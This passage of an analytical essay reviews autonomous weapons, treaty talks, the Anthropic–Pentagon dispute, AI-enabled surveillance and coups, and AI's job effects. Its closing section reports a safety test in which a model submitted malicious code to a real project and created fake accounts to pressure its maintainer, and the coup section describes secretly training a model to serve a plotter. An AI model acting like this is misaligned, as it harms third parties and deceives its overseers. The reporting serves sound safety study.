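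If that is right, Minab involved a human decision and is not a case of the weapons Hawking warned about. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school. Still, at that volume a human decision can add little to what the software proposed if the person approving the target has no time to check how old the intelligence is. Stop Killer Robots also distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, listing Iran and Gaza under military AI "more broadly".

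These cases support the early steps of the letter better than the later ones. Autonomous weapons became feasible within years, and the ICRC now describes an arms race in new military technology. Mass production has only partly arrived, since Russia and Ukraine build cheap drones in enormous numbers but people still pilot most of them. Libya comes closest to the fourth step, because a faction in a civil war obtained the Kargu-2 despite a UN arms embargo. However, that faction was a recognised government backed by Turkey. None of the three cases is a terrorist attack or a dictator's use of autonomous weapons against his own population, and none resembles the runaway exchange that Hawking feared in his book.

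CNAS's hopes have fared no better. The ICRC's reply to people who promise more humane weapons is that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair answer to anyone who expects technology alone to protect civilians, but it doesn't test CNAS's proposal, because armies did not fight those wars with autonomous weapons used only against military hardware in unpopulated areas. Minab is more instructive because, if outdated intelligence was the cause, the error had nothing to do with tired or frightened soldiers, and an autonomous weapon using the same information could have hit the same building.

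### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US government was using Anthropic's model, Claude, for military work, but broke with the company the day before the war on Iran began. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

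Amodei set out the company's position in a statement on 26 February 2026. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too. But he said today's AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making these weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

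The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Both sides said they wanted much the same thing for the present, but they fought over who had the authority to decide it. The department had a serious point, since voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. Anthropic answered that a supplier need not sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

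On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case went on. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

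Amodei's argument is closer to the CNAS reply than to the letter Hawking signed. An objection about reliability no longer applies once the weapons work well, but the signatories' main fear remains, because reliable weapons would be more useful to a dictator who wants to subdue a population or a warlord who wants to kill one ethnic group.

### The attempt at a treaty

Countries have been discussing the ban that Hawking and the other signatories wanted since before the letter was published. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and some mines. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, which is the ICRC's main example of a ban that came in time. However, members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

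In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase meant that the members had not committed to a binding treaty. That year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude one by 2026.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, moved faster, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later another by 166 to 3. In November 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution in committee, but the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against.

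By March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, was saying the Secretary-General's deadline would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, his group adopted its report by consensus. The report contains a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. CNAS had named an agreed definition as the first requirement eleven years earlier, in 2015. The group's report also requires human judgement and control over the weapons, and sets out measures to reduce risk and establish who is accountable.

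Delegates' remarks at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, show that the agreement had settled little. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted, and said that another mandate merely to discuss would resolve nothing. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could make war less harmful and that each state should choose its own form of human control. CNAS also argued that such weapons could make war less harmful, but it made the benefits depend on limits that the Russian delegate left out.

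The ICRC's proposal keeps those limits. It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. These rules are similar to those in a think tank's reply to Hawking's letter, but the ICRC wants a treaty to make them law.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such a treaty, according to a Reuters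 report that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling this a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The ministry is right that drafting an instrument goes beyond listing its elements. But the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can block a binding text in 2028 under the same rule, and the agreement gives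 them no new reason to change their minds. Guterres will not get the treaty he wanted before he leaves office at the end of December.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated outside the convention and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European countries have recently left that treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might lose members for similar reasons if the states that build most of these weapons stayed out.

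## Oppression, economic disruption and uncontrolled AI since 2016

Hawking named oppression as a separate danger from autonomous weapons. To rule people against their will, governments need more than weapons, and they have always depended on soldiers, police officers, officials and informers, any of whom can refuse to help. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army commanders decided not to fire on people defying a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country the next day. If AI could do enough of the work of soldiers and officials, rulers would need fewer people, and a refusal would matter less.

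### How AI could help a few people rule many

Of the people a repressive ruler relies on, informers are the easiest for AI to replace. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. It still missed most of what people said to each other. Software can transcribe phone calls, match faces across thousands of cameras and pick out messages that criticise the government, and watching one more person costs almost nothing. Cheap surveillance does less to reduce a ruler's dependence on the police, because people still have to make the arrests.

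Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument to soldiers and officials in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They considered future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also discussed the report in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

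They described three ways such systems would make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the government might then install it throughout the armed forces without realizing this. Or a small group could have sole use of a model far more capable than anyone else's and use it for planning and hacking that would otherwise take a large staff.

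In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within three hours. Machines that carried out Yoon's orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

The best objection is that a plotter would have to acquire these machines before anyone else could respond. Armies are still made up of people, and replacing them with robots would take years of purchases that legislators, officers and foreign governments could see. Several companies and countries are also building advanced AI, so a plotter's opponents would have capable systems of their own. This is a good answer to the fear that one group will have sole use of the best model, but a weaker one to the fear of a president who already commands the armed forces, because an opposition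 party with an equally capable model would still have no troops.

A plotter would also have to trust the machines. Someone who replaces disloyal soldiers with misaligned AI exchanges one danger for another, and may have nobody left to help switch it off. That risk might deter a careful plotter but not a desperate one, so much depends on which orders developers build the machines to refuse. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could restrain a ruler more effectively than frightened conscripts do, though somebody would have to decide which orders were unlawful.

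### Facial recognition and protest in China

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The evidence concerns governments already in power, and the most careful study of whether AI helps them is about China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local authorities bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest and whether the purchases worked. According to ScienceBlog, the study compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

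Purchases of facial-recognition AI rose after local unrest. Unrest often dies down by itself, so a fall in protest after a purchase wouldn't show that the technology had worked. To test its effect, the economists used the weather, because people protest more on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than in places that had bought little, which suggests that the purchases held protest down.

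The companies gained too. After winning government contracts, they developed more products for commercial customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export. MIT News described a cycle in which AI quells dissent and the spending on it strengthens the country's AI industry. Beraja and colleagues found that repression spurred innovation in this industry, whereas people have often hoped that it would eventually stifle innovation and so weaken the state that relied on it.

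There are two reasons for caution about the effect on protest. The authorities bought high-resolution cameras as well as software, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the cameras and of the police who acted on what they saw. The unrest figures also come from news reports. If the places that bought the most AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall further than it did.

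*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, reported that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States. This shows that governments outside China want the technology, but not that it works for them.

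The political scientist Minxin Pei argued in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance relies mainly on the Communist Party's organisation, with its police, neighbourhood officials and enormous number of informers, rather than on technology. He argued that the party built most of this organisation before it had advanced technology. If he is right, facial recognition has made an existing system more effective but could not replace it, and a government without such an organisation would get much less from the same cameras.

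The protests of November 2022 fit both views. Crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions despite the surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But police then used phone data and facial recognition to find participants, which made joining a protest riskier afterwards.

### Repression with and without AI

Governments were tightening control of the internet well before they had much AI. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, a report by Freedom House (2025), an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that global internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 27 countries and improved in 17. The decline therefore began around 2011, when few governments had useful AI for reading text or recognising faces.

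Many of the worst measures still don't require AI. Kenya had the steepest fall in the 2025 edition after its government cut internet connections for several hours during protests over taxes and arrested hundreds of demonstrators. Bangladesh had the largest improvement, following the uprising in which the army refused to shoot.

AI has changed propaganda more than it has changed shutdowns and arrests. Of the 21 conditions that Freedom House scores, manipulation of online information has worsened the most consistently over the 15 years. Common methods include paid commenters posing as ordinary users, imitation news sites, friendly influencers and misleading AI-generated content. In its 2023 edition, the organisation counted at least 47 governments that used commentators to steer online discussion, but found AI-generated text, images or audio used in politics in at least 16 countries. Those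 counts are old, and AI has become much better and cheaper since.

AI has also clearly changed censorship. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the 2023 edition warned that AI made censorship, surveillance and disinformation faster, cheaper and more effective. The edition found that at least 21 countries had laws requiring or encouraging internet platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities disliked. Software can check every post before anyone sees it, whereas a human censor can read only a few thousand a day.

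New rules requiring websites to verify their users' identities could make AI surveillance more powerful, even though the rules don't involve AI. Freedom House noted that both democratic and autocratic governments are adopting them, in some cases for the legitimate purpose of protecting children. Software that finds critical posts is much more useful to a ruler if every post has a real name attached. The worry also applies to democracies, since mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow in its dispute with the Department of War.

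### Jobs

Economists have much better data on employment than anyone has on repression, but they disagree about what it means. The best-known evidence of disruption comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025. It used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do, known as exposure, and compared workers of different ages.

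The first version reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The August 2026 revision uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest by the end, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

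The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found little change across the labour market as a whole. In October 2025 its researchers and colleagues at the Brookings Institution reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. They also found no sign that more of the unemployed were coming from exposed jobs. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

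These findings are compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. Martha Gimbel of the Yale lab told Fortune (2026) that real disruption would show up as massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. Those are good tests for mass layoffs, but they could miss a graduate who never gets a first programming job and works in a shop instead.

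Whether AI caused the gap is harder to settle. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford researchers pointed out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap is smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers account for education. Because jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, accounting for education may remove either the effect of some other cause or part of AI's own effect.

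Two papers from September 2026 reached different conclusions about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reported that for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Some of the difference comes from what each paper measured. Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates as a group, not just those in the most exposed subjects, and unemployment figures don't capture graduates who take lower-paid jobs.

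In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a larger figure. The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the American economy had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. The starting date supports this caution, since few firms could have replaced many office workers with the AI available in April 2023.

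AI's abilities have grown much faster than any of these effects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about sixteen times as much. Over a roughly similar period, from July 2025 to June 2026, the Stanford gap widened by four percentage points.

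AI's success on freelance projects doesn't translate directly into job losses, for several reasons. A freelance project comes with clear instructions and ends with a file that a client can judge, whereas most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggested that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves. Somebody also has to check every project done by an agent that fails on more than half of them. The payroll data stop in June 2026, five months before the model that scored 41.3% came out, so they can't show what employers will do with it.

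### "A will of its own"

The clearest recent case of an AI system acting against people's wishes came during a safety test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

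In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted but called the incident serious. Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, which would be an innocent explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by recreating the situation in a closed environment. Mythos 5 often reached the same conclusion for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.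 A simple misunderstanding therefore can't explain all the behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, although newer Claude models attacked less often.

This is misalignment, but only part of what Hawking feared. By "a will of its own" he most likely meant goals that conflict with people's, and here people had supplied the goal. The model pursued it at a stranger's expense and by means nobody had approved, much as the engineer in Hawking's analogy floods the anthill to build a dam. Boden's remark that machines might find solutions "which don't suit us" also fits. The test does not show that Mythos 5 had an aim of its own that lasted from one task to the next, or that it was trying to survive or gain power. It also does not show that the model felt or wanted anything, though the danger Hawking described doesn't require that.

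Whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe depends partly on how capable the model is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

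The limited ability of AI models is reassuring only until they improve, and AI is now helping to improve them. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined this separate danger, which is close to the self-improvement that Hawking and his co-authors described in 2014. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
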